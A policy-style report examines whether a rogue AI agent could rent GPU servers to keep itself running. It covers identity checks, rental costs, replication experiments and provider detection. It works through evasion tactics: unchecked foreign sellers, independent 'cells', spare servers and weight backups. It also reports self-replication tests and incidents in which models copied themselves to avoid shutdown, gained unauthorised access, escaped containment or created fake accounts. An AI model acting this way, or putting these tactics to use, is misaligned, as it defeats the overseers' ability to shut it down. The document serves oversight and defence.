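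The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) accepted the aim of the proposed customer checks but considered them burdensome, especially for small firms, and ineffective at scale. Banking shows how large the cost of such checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022, although this covers much more than identifying customers.

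The bureau responded by letting providers adjust their checks to their size and risk. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm, noted that small resellers could adopt their provider's identification programme by agreement instead of building one, and that companies would have a year to comply. Checks also look much easier to afford for whole GPU servers than for cheap web hosting, because the rent is so much higher. If checking a new customer costs $20, the check would take most of a month's rent for the median virtual server that MaxiDed sold without permission for abuse, which was $25, but less than 5% of one day's rent for eight H100s.

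The privacy objection is harder to answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) objected that the proposal would give the Commerce Department customer records without the subpoena, court order or warrant that US law on stored communications requires. It also warned that providers would become attractive targets for attackers if they collected sensitive information about all their users. A breach could expose copies of passports, which contain details that customers can't change, such as their dates of birth.

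Egan and Heim reply that providers can run their scheme without reading customers' code or data, and that companies have already given the same ownership details to their banks. The first point doesn't address CDT's concerns, which are about identity records. The second is stronger, but each extra copy of a record gives thieves another chance to steal it. Limiting checks to GPU servers would put fewer people at risk, and leaving the records with the seller until a court demands them would answer much of the objection about government access. Neither measure would protect the records from a break-in at the seller.

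Businesses might also move abroad. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) predicts that the proposal would make American cloud companies less competitive without stopping abuse. Egan and Heim concede that the customers who care most about privacy might go to countries with looser rules, and they want the United States to persuade its allies to adopt similar checks. Feldgoise and Dohmen are more optimistic about the United States acting alone. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, they call customer identification an important step despite its limits, and they would have the United States wait for allies only before monitoring AI training.

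For stopping rogue agents, the commercial loss matters less than the fact that an agent can also turn to a seller in a country without checks, since it doesn't need a local office or a familiar brand. Pressure from chip sellers could reach neoclouds in more countries, but resellers don't buy chips, so it would bind them only through their suppliers.

The last objection is that bad customers will lie. Some of the comments from 2021 predicted that skilled attackers would avoid identity verification. Banks have the same problem with shell companies, and Egan and Heim hoped that a new US register of companies' real owners would help. The register became much less useful for this in March 2025, when the Treasury exempted American companies from it.

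Checks can be useful even if some people get past them. A false identity takes work to prepare, and a customer who loses an account must prepare another if sellers share the details of those they expel. Egan and Heim suggest ways to share these details without revealing whole customer lists, though they note that competition law might be an obstacle. Enforcement also matters. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 fine on the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

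Instead of checking identities, sellers can judge customers by their behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* sets out the drawbacks of identity checks and favours programmes to deter abuse. The 2024 proposal would have exempted providers that ran such programmes. These programmes make sense against spam and cyberattacks, which leave traces. They would probably be less effective against an agent whose server gives nobody a reason to complain, unless the provider's monitoring detected something unusual during the rental.

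Identity checks are therefore more useful against a quiet agent than against an ordinary criminal, who tends to attract complaints eventually. They would still fail if a real person rented the server in their own name and let the agent use it, but investigators who later found the server would know whom to question.

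## How much GPU capacity an agent would need, and what it would cost

Sellers ask the fewest questions of customers who rent a single server. Whether a rogue AI agent could run on one server depends mostly on how much memory its model needs, which also largely determines the rent.

### Fitting the weights into memory

To run a model at a useful speed, GPUs have to hold all its parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in their own memory. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. People who run large models often round the parameters from 16 bits to 8 or 4, usually with little loss of quality. At 4 bits, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, 80 GB on each GPU, so it can hold a model of that size with 140 GB to spare.

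Real models leave less memory to spare. Digital Applied, a vendor that blogs about AI development, puts the 4-bit version of Kimi K2 Thinking, a published trillion-parameter model, at 600 GB. Only part of that model uses 4-bit numbers, and the rest takes more space per parameter. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6* estimates that a later version also needs about eight H100s.

The remaining 40 GB is working memory. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes, the server stores intermediate results so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again. For Kimi K2, these take roughly 70 kB per token, so 40 GB would hold at most about 570,000 tokens, enough for two conversations at the model's maximum length of 256,000 tokens. In practice it would hold fewer tokens because the software needs memory too. An agent could run several copies of itself on the server, but only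 if each kept its conversations fairly short.

Larger models need more than one such server. The model card *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters for a newer open-weight model, which comes to 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. The published files reportedly take up 1.54 TB, which would fit on three servers with eight H100s each, or on one server with eight B300s, each with 288 GB of memory.

An even larger model came up in the online forum discussion where a commenter reported renting three servers without an identity check. One participant assumed 5 TB of weights at 4 bits each, which implies 10 trillion parameters, and thought eight to twelve H100 servers might hold them. Eight would leave only 120 GB for working memory, so the upper end of the range is more realistic. No published model discussed here is that large, so the estimate applies mainly to an agent with stolen weights.

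An agent could also use a smaller model. A model with 120 billion parameters takes 60 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it would fit on one H100, an eighth of a server. It would probably be worse at earning money and avoiding mistakes.

Even twelve servers would provide only about 13% of the computing power at which the November 2026 rule on remote access applies.

### Splitting a model across servers

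When a model is too big for one server, each server can hold some of the model's layers, the processing steps that every token passes through in order. Each server runs its layers and sends the result to the next. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. It needs much less communication than splitting each layer across all the GPUs, so an ordinary data-centre network might be fast enough.

Another participant in the forum discussion estimated how fast this would be for a model with 10 trillion parameters at 8 bits each, or 10 TB, spread over 20 servers with eight H100s each:

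1. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of 32,768 numbers. At one byte per number, each server sends about 32 kB per token to the next.
2. A connection of 1 GB per second can carry roughly 30,000 such lists per second. The participant halved this to 15,000 to allow for imperfect use of the connection.
3. The participant assumed that the model uses only a quarter of its parameters for each token. With two operations per parameter used, a token takes 5 trillion operations, or 250 billion on each of the 20 servers.
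4. At 15,000 tokens per second, each server performs 3.75 quadrillion operations per second, which is 20–25% of its peak.

The participant called 1 GB per second borderline but probably workable, and described the estimate as a hasty reconstruction from old spreadsheets. It would look much worse with an unreliable connection, GPUs that have a different ratio of speed to memory, or a model that uses a smaller share of its parameters for each token. Such a model gives the servers less work per token, but they still have to send the same 32 kB, so they spend more of their time waiting for the network.

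Kimi K3 is a good test of this weakness because it uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, or about 4%. But it represents each token with only 7,168 numbers, which take about 7 kB at one byte each, so the same connection could carry about 140,000 tokens per second. If we halve that again and divide the work among three servers, each would run at about 31% of its peak, or about 15% with two bytes per number. The estimate is therefore still reasonably good for this model, at least if the servers don't have to exchange much else.

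An agent may need far less speed than this. A hundred copies of it, each processing 50 tokens per second, would send about 36 MB per second between the servers running Kimi K3, and much more whenever they read long documents.

Distance is a bigger problem. Each token has to pass through all the servers before the model can start on the next. This adds a few milliseconds per token if the servers are in one city, but it might add 0.3 seconds if they are on three continents. At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens would take at least five minutes.

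Splitting the model across sellers also makes the agent more fragile. If it rented one server from each of 20 sellers, each would see only a small customer, but the model would stop whenever any of the 20 servers went offline. Suppose each rental has a 1% chance per day of ending unexpectedly because of a hardware fault, a payment problem or a suspicious seller. A single server would last about 100 days on average, but a chain of 20 would break about every five days. The agent could keep spare servers ready, but it would have to pay for them.

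### The rent for a month

Published rental prices for the H100 differ widely. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the average neocloud deal in mid-October at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price, based on 36 listings, at $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the going rate at $2.95 by 28 November. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists an eight-H100 server from AWS, sold as a prepaid Capacity Block, at $47.76 an hour, or $5.97 per GPU.

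| Price used | Per GPU-hour | One server for 30 days | Ten servers for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud transactions, mid-October | $2.74 | $15,800 | $158,000 |
| Implied market price, 28 November | $2.95 | $17,000 | $170,000 |
| Median advertised price, mid-October | $3.53 | $20,300 | $203,000 |
| AWS Capacity Block, October | $5.97 | $34,400 | $344,000 |

A new customer who wants one server without talking to a salesperson will probably pay the advertised price. CoreWeave requires a bank transfer instead of a card above $20,000. A month's bill is just over that threshold at the advertised price and just under it at the November rate.

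Pooled networks are not necessarily cheaper than neoclouds. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), an article published by the pooled network Akash, gives Akash's price as $2.73 per GPU-hour, close to the neocloud transaction price. Interruptible capacity, which the seller can take back at short notice, sometimes costs less than $2. Most customers dislike it for long jobs, but it would suit an agent that can already survive a shutdown. At $2 per GPU-hour, one server would cost $11,500 a month.

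At the November rate, the three H100 servers for Kimi K3 would cost about $51,000 a month. One B300 server would cost more, about $62,500 a month at $10.85 per GPU-hour, but the agent would deal with only one seller and wouldn't need a network between servers. Running the 5 TB model on eight to twelve H100 servers would cost between $136,000 and $204,000 a month.

These figures can change quickly. The Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the hourly H100 rental rate on the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 within the month ending in early September. That increase adds $3,400 to the monthly bill for one server, so an agent that barely covered its costs in August would have lost money in September.

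### Minimum contracts

When GPUs are scarce, an agent may be unable to rent them even if it has the money. SemiAnalysis reported that in spring 2026 some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers. The price history in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* marks H100s without a fixed term as sold out in February, March and April.

One-year contracts cost between $2.10 and $2.70 per GPU-hour in April, and contracts of three months or longer typically required a 25% prepayment. Renting one eight-GPU server for a year would therefore cost $147,000 to $189,000, and an agent would typically have to pay $37,000 to $47,000 of that, or three months' rent, before it could run its model there.

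A one-year commitment would be hard to enforce against an agent that no court can find. The agent could make the prepayment, use the server for as long as it could and then disappear. But sellers know that customers sometimes default, so they have a reason to check a customer's finances before signing a $150,000 contract that they don't have when selling a prepaid week. These checks probably keep out more agents than the price of a long minimum term does.

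Short rentals remain the obvious choice for an agent. SemiAnalysis mentions Runpod and Lambda as companies that specialise in them, and SF Compute's exchange sells single servers by the minute. These sellers rarely change their prices and instead run out of servers when demand is high, so an agent that relied on them could have enough money and still find nothing to rent.

### Earning the rent

One server at the November rate costs $23.60 an hour, or about $4,000 a week. To illustrate the danger, Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, supposed that a GPU costs $1 an hour and asked whether an AI could steadily earn that much without help. If it could, the number of copies might grow exponentially, at least for a while. An agent running a trillion-parameter model on one H100 server would have to earn about 24 times as much.

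*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI agents could cover their own costs. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires the resources it needs and keeps operating without human involvement. Such an agent breaks even when its expected revenue covers the cost of model inference, tools, servers, storage, transaction fees and failed attempts. The paper considers such agents possible in the near term but doesn't claim that any exist yet.

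Qu and colleagues' evidence on agents' income is thin. One agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, according to a LinkedIn post by its builder. That would pay for eight and a half hours on an H100 server. They also mention agents that manage cryptocurrency, but note that most of these depend on issuing novelty coins, a fragile source of income.

They also cite the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects on which the best agents completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. This counts against their case, but the result dates from 2025 and AI agents have improved greatly since then, so it is no longer a good reason to think an agent couldn't do paid work.

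Qu and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 an hour for the model MiniMax M2.5. This seems to be the price of buying the model's outputs from a company that serves many customers from the same servers. An agent that rents its own server has to pay for all of it, even when the agent is idle. To get its cost down to $1 an hour per copy, it would have to keep about 24 copies busy around the clock, and each copy would need paying work.

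Qu and colleagues reply to such doubts that an agent needn't be profitable all the time or at everything, since it could work in a narrow field or only when business is good. This is a fair point for an agent that rents by the hour, but it wouldn't help one that had signed a one-year contract. Between jobs, the hourly renter could keep its weights in ordinary storage, for perhaps $15 a month per 600 GB, and leave a small program running to look for work.

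They also expect falling infrastructure costs to make more kinds of work profitable. Better models and software have made outputs cheaper, but H100 rents rose in 2026. An agent could also benefit from the better software, but so could its competitors.

Competition is probably the biggest obstacle to an agent earning money through legitimate work. Ordinary companies can run the same published model without hiding, losing prepaid rent or opening new accounts after each shutdown. A commenter replying to Segerie argued that such companies would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of computing. If so, an agent with higher costs would lose money on every job. It would need some advantage, such as stolen weights better than any published model, or a line of work that legitimate companies avoid.

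Qu and colleagues worry that an agent seeking steady income to rent GPUs may drift into spam or fraud because they pay better. Victims would have a reason to complain, and investigators could trace the money to the agent's GPU server even if the attacks came from another machine. In the discussion *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?*, one participant expects agents that do freelance work or sell software to be much harder to detect than criminal ones.

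A human sponsor could pay for the agent's server. Qu and colleagues point out that some developers might release an agent as an experiment, or build one that sends them a share of its profits. Someone willing to spend $17,000 could give an agent a month on a server and perhaps an account. But a developer who shared a wallet with the agent could stop it by withdrawing the money.

### Replacing servers faster than they disappear

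An agent that covers its costs can still lose its only server. Qu and colleagues therefore say that, to persist, an agent must also start new copies faster than others shut down the existing ones.

The agent's profit limits how fast it can rent more servers. Suppose each server costs $4,000 a week, paid a week in advance, and earns 10% more than its rent. The $400 weekly surplus would take ten weeks to cover the first week's rent on another server, so the group would shrink if servers lasted less than ten weeks on average. If each server earned twice its rent, that threshold would fall to one week.

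Meeting the condition on average doesn't guarantee survival. If copies start twice as often as they are shut down, and each shutdown is independent of the others, a group that begins with one server still has a 50% chance of dying out. With five servers, the chance is about 3%. The best time to stop such a group is therefore early on.

### Copying the weights and finding a new server

Copying 500 GB at ten gigabits per second takes just under seven minutes. Kimi K3's files would take about 21 minutes and the 5 TB model 67 minutes. At one gigabit per second, each copy would take ten times as long. The new server then needs a few more minutes to install the software and load the weights into the GPUs.

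The agent can't copy anything from a server that its provider has already switched off, so it needs a backup of its model's weights in separate storage. The exception is a published model, which it can download again. It would also have to back up its records, its passwords and whatever gives it access to its money, but these take up very little space.

Finding an available server can take far longer than the copying. Contrary Research cites brokers who put demand at 50 times supply. This figure is anecdotal and probably counts some buyers several times, because they ask more than one broker. It is also a poor guide to the wait for a single server, since many of those buyers want hundreds. The "sold out" entries in SemiAnalysis' price history are more informative, because they concern rentals without a fixed term. An agent that lost its server in February might have had to search for weeks.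 If the search took one week, the seven minutes of copying would be less than 0.1% of the total delay.

In a glut like the one in December 2026, the search might be over in minutes. An agent that already had an account could then be running again in less than half an hour. Opening a new account might take longer than everything else, especially if the seller asked for documents.

During a shortage, an agent could protect itself by renting a spare server from another company in advance. For a trillion-parameter model, this would raise the monthly cost from $17,000 to $34,000, though the agent could use the spare for paid work in the meantime. Shortages therefore make each agent more expensive to run, even if no seller is looking for it.

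### Would growth give agents away?

Participants in the forum discussion disagreed about how hard it would be to stop agents that had money. One argued that more copies do more work but also make the agents easier to detect and shut down. This participant thought it would be hard to prevent the crimes that might fund the agents, but relatively easy to stop the agents from paying for computing. A commenter replying to Segerie similarly argued that agents spending a lot of money would have to deceive law enforcement while constantly evading attempts to shut them down.

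The other side argued that eliminating every agent might be hard, even with a concerted effort. Agents could recruit people to set up fake AI startups, collect deliveries or buy GPUs in shops. They could split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with its own security, so that finding one wouldn't expose the rest. The participant who made this argument compared the agents to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have often survived expensive efforts to destroy them.

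The two sides disagreed less than this suggests. The defender of the cells agreed that the world could limit the agents' scale and shut them out of most of the GPU supply. They also said explicitly that they were not predicting that agents would get 5% of all GPUs, or that survival would be enough for a takeover. They were mainly asking whether anyone could eliminate every agent, while the other side was mainly asking whether agents could become powerful.

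On payment, the sceptic seems to describe what sellers could do rather than what they do now, since most ask little of their customers. Another participant doubted that stopping payments would be easy, because it would require controlling who buys or rents individual eight-GPU servers.

Cells would work better with a smaller model. With a trillion-parameter model, each cell would need one server, costing $17,000 a month, which a small business could afford. A hundred such cells would cost $1.7 million a month, but no seller would have to see more than one. With the 5 TB model, a single cell would need at least eight servers, costing $136,000 a month. In spring 2026, many providers couldn't have supplied eight servers. A cell that rented all its servers from one small neocloud would also be a fairly important customer, and somebody there would probably want to meet it.

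Having many cells isn't enough either. Suppose there are 100 cells, each with a 50% chance of losing its server in any given month, and none can replace a lost server. After seven months, there is about a 46% chance that all 100 are gone. To last for years, cells must replace the servers they lose, so each needs income, new accounts and available servers.

Cells could help each other with money, but the payments would connect them. An investigator who found one cell might be able to trace the others through a shared wallet, even if each rented from a different reseller under a different name. If the cells kept their finances separate, any that couldn't pay its rent would close.

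## What tests and incidents show about agents obtaining computers

To rent a GPU server, an agent has to find a seller, open an account, pay, install its model and keep the rental going. Researchers have mostly tested the installation step, and their experiments show much less about how agents deal with sellers. The best-documented experiments used models from 2024 and the first half of 2025, which are weak by current standards.

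### Tests of separate skills

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new problems in the wild. The agent had to log in to AWS, start a cloud machine and install GPT-J, an openly published model, according to a comparison in Pan, Dai and colleagues' *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). OpenAI and Google DeepMind later tested similar skills and concluded, between April 2024 and February 2025, that their models could complete only a few of the key tasks, but those models are long out of date.

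The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, also tested the necessary skills one at a time in RepliBench (2025). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such studies, treats the results as weak evidence that the models of the time could not replicate on their own. However, measured self-replication ability rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to AISI figures cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

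An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks may have a much higher or lower chance of completing a whole rental. If it had a 60% chance at each of five steps and one attempt at each, it would get through all five only 8% of the time. With three attempts per step, the figure would be 72%, assuming the attempts are independent. A lot therefore depends on whether the agent can try again after failing. It can go to another seller if one turns it away, but it may have no second attempt if it sends its only money to a fraudulent seller.

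### Copying to a machine within reach

Pan and colleagues tested the whole copying process. They connected 32 language models, with 1.7 to 123 billion parameters, to a program that could run commands, and told each resulting agent to replicate itself. They used openly published models because a copy that relied on a company's model would stop working if the company switched the model off.

The agent started in a container with seven GPUs. Its instructions included the address of a login service and the passkey. When the agent gave the passkey, the service opened a second container, with one GPU, on the same physical server. The agent then had to transfer its weights and code, work out which software was missing, install it and start the copy. A trial succeeded if the copy answered a greeting within the time limit, which was two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the others.

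Eleven of the 32 agents succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, which used Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each succeeded in seven. An agent using a model of about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a decent home computer, succeeded in three.

Ten trials give only a rough idea of an agent's ability. Seven successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. An agent that could copy itself a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of failing all ten trials, so the study may have missed one or two capable agents.

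The age of the models matters more. All of them came out in January 2025 or earlier, and Pan and colleagues found that more capable models tended to succeed more often (success had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a general benchmark). Current published models would probably do considerably better. A trillion-parameter model would be harder to install, however, because it needs a whole server, while the largest model in the study fits on a single GPU if compressed. Widely available software handles most of the extra work.

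### Adding copies in a cluster

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes an experiment in which nobody told the agents to copy themselves. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster managed by Kubernetes, a program that starts and stops software across many machines. The researchers told each agent to keep its request queue and response time at healthy levels, and gave it a manual for the cluster. If requests piled up, it could start more copies of itself.

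The researchers ran ten trials with each of 21 configurations of 18 models. Ten configurations started at least one copy in every trial, while three never did. Some started far more copies than necessary. Qwen-2.5-72B started too many in all ten trials, and the Claude models never did.

These rates are less alarming than they look, because starting more copies of an overloaded service takes one command and is what a human operator would normally do. The cluster already had a packaged version of the agent ready to launch. For the proprietary models, the copy contained only the agent's program, because the model stayed on its company's servers. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledges that this makes the comparison with open models unfair. A 100% success rate is therefore evidence that a model can operate a cluster, but it provides very little evidence about whether the model could leave one.

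Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) added a harder scenario in a February update to the same report. The agent had to keep its service available while an automated process repeatedly shut down the agent's copies. Starting more copies in the same group helped only briefly, because the process shut those down too. To succeed, the agent had to set up a separate group that the process did not target.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed this in seven of ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 in five and Claude Sonnet 4 in four. Fourteen of the 21 configurations never did. Qwen-2.5-72B started new copies in eight trials, but always in the group that was being cut back. An agent renting GPUs would make the same mistake if it kept opening accounts with the company that had just expelled it.

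The update's self-replication results cover the same models as the 2025 report, although the update also lists newer models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results therefore don't indicate what the best agents of late 2026 would do.

### Renting from a stranger

In these experiments, the researchers had set up the destination machine and tested whether the agent could copy a model to it. Renting a machine from a stranger is a different task, because the agent has to persuade the seller, or at least pay them.

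| Step in a real rental | Pan and colleagues | Shanghai AI Lab and Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Find a seller with a free server | Not tested; the researchers supplied the machine | Not tested; the cluster was already running |
| Open an account and pass any checks | The agent used a passkey from its instructions | The agent already had access |
| Pay | No payment | No payment |
| Move the weights and install the model | Tested, between containers on one server | Mostly unnecessary; the agent launched a packaged version |
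| Deal with a shutdown | One run, on the same machine | Tested in 2026, within one cluster |
| Keep the server for months | Trials lasted up to two hours | Not tested |

The technical part of Pan and colleagues' experiment would probably also work on a rented GPU server. Once a customer has paid, the server is an ordinary computer that accepts commands over the internet, much like the second container in the experiment. It might even be easier to use, since sellers publish instructions and want their customers to succeed.

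The experiments are therefore more informative about an agent with a human sponsor than about one acting alone. If someone gives the agent a funded account, Pan and colleagues tested most of the remaining work. Without a sponsor, the agent must first get an email address, a way to pay and, with stricter sellers, an identity that passes a check. Neither Pan and colleagues' experiment nor the Shanghai ones included a seller that could refuse the agent.

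*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* rates Pan and colleagues' study as weak evidence for autonomous replication and AISI's RepliBench as weak evidence against it. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues tested a few connected steps while AISI tested many separate ones. No agent in either study kept replicating without help while also having to acquire resources and avoid detection.

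An agent could also try to break into computers instead of renting them, the subject of *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. Success would show that an agent can get computers without a seller, but not that it can deceive one. The owner of a hacked computer might also notice that its expensive GPUs are busy, which would be expected if a paying tenant were using them.

### The incidents of 2026

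AI agents took several unauthorised actions on real computer systems in 2026, but none of the agents is known to have rented GPUs or copied its own weights in these incidents.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that its Claude models had acted in unintended ways on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic sorts the cases into four groups: Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data, or got around the limits of its own browsing tool. None of the groups concerns rented computers or copied weights. Anthropic deliberately gives few details of individual cases, so outsiders can't check each one, but it rates their real-world impact as minimal, which it probably wouldn't have done if a model had set itself up on somebody else's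 GPUs.

Anthropic considers four earlier incidents more serious. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

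One of the four incidents happened in January 2026. Anthropic had transcripts of what its model did, but its first search missed the relevant ones, and it found the incident only in August. A company that rents out bare-metal servers has no such transcripts to search.

The incident closest to an agent opening a false account happened at AISI in July. AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against misuse. It went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, the model created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI found no real-world harm.

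The fake accounts show that a current model will sometimes invent people without being asked, at least if it thinks this will help with a task. A rogue agent secretly renting GPUs might need to do the same, but the seller would also want money and might ask for something harder to fake than a username.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment on 20 September. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for about two and a half more hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October.

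There is no public evidence that this model copied its weights or rented a server. It had enough time to copy them if its connection was fast enough. Sending 500 GB in two and three-quarter hours takes about 400 megabits per second, which is ordinary for a data centre but may be far more than the model's limited access allowed. The bigger obstacle is that the weights are usually stored on different machines from the agent's program, so the program can have internet access but no copy of the weights.

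OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out the company's new precautions. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). That would have helped in September because the model was running on OpenAI's own GPUs, but it wouldn't help against a copy on someone else's server.

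### Would an agent try?

Pan and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so the success rates measure how well agents can do it. There is weaker evidence that agents would replicate without being told to. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as measured ability rose. Models have tried to copy themselves or their weights in other controlled tests, but usually after researchers set up a situation that prompted it.

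In one of their extra scenarios, Pan and colleagues asked an agent to keep its system running through an upgrade. According to a file on its computer, the upgrade would permanently shut down the old version because of the risk that it would replicate itself. The agent copied itself to another machine. Nobody had told it to do so, but the idea was in the file, and copying was a fairly natural way to keep the system running. Pan and colleagues describe one such run, which doesn't show how often this would happen.

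In a Shanghai AI Lab test of the effect of pressure, OpenAI's o4-mini started copies in nine of ten trials under the normal instructions. That fell to two trials when the researchers forbade it to use the cluster's resources, and rose to three when they also threatened to shut it down if it failed. Shanghai AI Lab interprets the increase as greater willingness to break rules under threat, but the increase in copying was only one trial.

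Liu and colleagues make a similar claim about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They say its success rate rose from 0% to 70% when its survival was threatened. The 0% appears to come from the earlier runs in which the researchers had banned the use of resources. Without the ban, the model had started copies in all ten trials. The change in instructions, rather than a survival motive, could therefore explain the increase.

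The real incidents suggest a different motive. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them to the company's own security failures and to its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An agent with these faults might rent a GPU server because its assigned machine was too slow. The rental would be unauthorised, but the agent would have no particular reason to copy its own weights to the server or to hide for months.

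A model's inclination to escape matters more when a company keeps the weights on its own servers, because the model would have to try to leave. There is little evidence so far that models do this. Anyone can download a published model and tell it to copy itself, so its inclinations matter only if it refuses. In Pan and colleagues' tests, at least 11 models cooperated.

### From short trials to months of rent

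Testing agents with a simulated seller would be safer than using a real one, but the test's designer has to decide how strictly the seller checks buyers. An agent's success means little if the seller accepts any properly completed form. Requiring a passport in every case makes the test too hard, because an agent in the real market could look for a less strict seller. A fair test would offer many sellers with different rules, as the market does.

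Agents may also behave differently if they suspect a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated AISI's test and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. We therefore can't dismiss an agent's lies to a simulated seller on the grounds that it knew the seller was fake, because it might decide the same about a real seller.

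Giving the agent credentials is a more serious limitation of these tests, because it removes the step that sellers control most directly. A passkey in the instructions works every time, but if an agent has to buy access, its bank card may fail, and the seller can ask for more documents after accepting the first payment.

Short trials mainly miss problems that take a long time to appear. Ten two-hour trials give 20 hours of observation. If a fatal problem occurred about once a week on average, the trials would have only about an 11% chance of revealing it. An agent with that failure rate would look reliable in the laboratory but have little chance of lasting a month.

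The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete gives some idea of how quickly their ability to obtain computers is improving. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an update from earlier in 2026 in which the best model had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about five hours. That length was doubling about every four months, and at that rate it would have reached roughly 20 hours eight months later. Renting a server for a month means keeping it running for 720 hours, but most of those hours require no difficult decisions. A simple script can pay the bill and restart the model after a crash. The agent needs to think only when something unusual happens, such as a price rise, a question from the seller or a sudden shutdown.

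Researchers could test this with the agreement of several GPU sellers. They would give an agent a budget and a harmless model, and ask it to keep the model running for three months. The sellers' managers would know about the experiment, but the staff who approve accounts and handle problems would not. In one version the researchers would supply a verified account, and in another the agent would have to open its own. Comparing the results would show how much the sellers' checks hinder the agent.

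## What providers can detect and how they cut a customer off

A seller that rents a server to an agent for three months has that long to notice something odd. It collects plenty of records in that time, but few show who is instructing the model or whether anyone authorised those instructions.

### Four roles for companies that rent out GPUs

*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, argues that governments could use GPU sellers as intermediaries, who would protect models from theft, keep records on customers, verify what customers are doing, and enforce rules by restricting access. Record-keeping mostly means storing data that sellers already collect, while verification requires someone to analyse it. Instead of closing an account, a seller could halt one job or reduce a customer's computing power while it investigates. The paper's examples of systems that a provider might disable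 include an AI that behaves like a computer worm, which is close to a rogue agent copying itself.

The scheme is designed for companies that develop the most capable models, and it would filter out smaller customers by size. Like Egan and Heim's threshold for identity checks, it would therefore miss an agent on a single server.

If a seller checked one server's records, the bill would give an upper limit on the customer's computing, power readings would show when the GPUs were busy, and network records would show how much data went in and out, when, and to which addresses. An agent's server would download several hundred gigabytes of model weights and take in very little after that. A hundred copies of the agent, each writing 50 tokens per second at about four bytes per token, would send only 20 kB of text per second. A company running a chatbot from one server would leave much the same records.

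A large transfer out of the server would be more suspicious. A customer who only runs a model has no everyday reason to send out 600 GB, so a rogue agent might be copying its weights elsewhere. Companies also move models between clouds when prices change, however, so the seller would have grounds to ask the customer about the transfer, but probably not to shut anything down.

### Telling training, inference and mining apart

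Researchers have trained classifiers to infer from such readings what a GPU is doing. This works because different jobs place different physical demands on the GPU. To train a model, GPUs run text through it, work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and then update the parameters. Inference needs only the first of these steps. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, calculate that training therefore takes about three times as much energy per token as inference.

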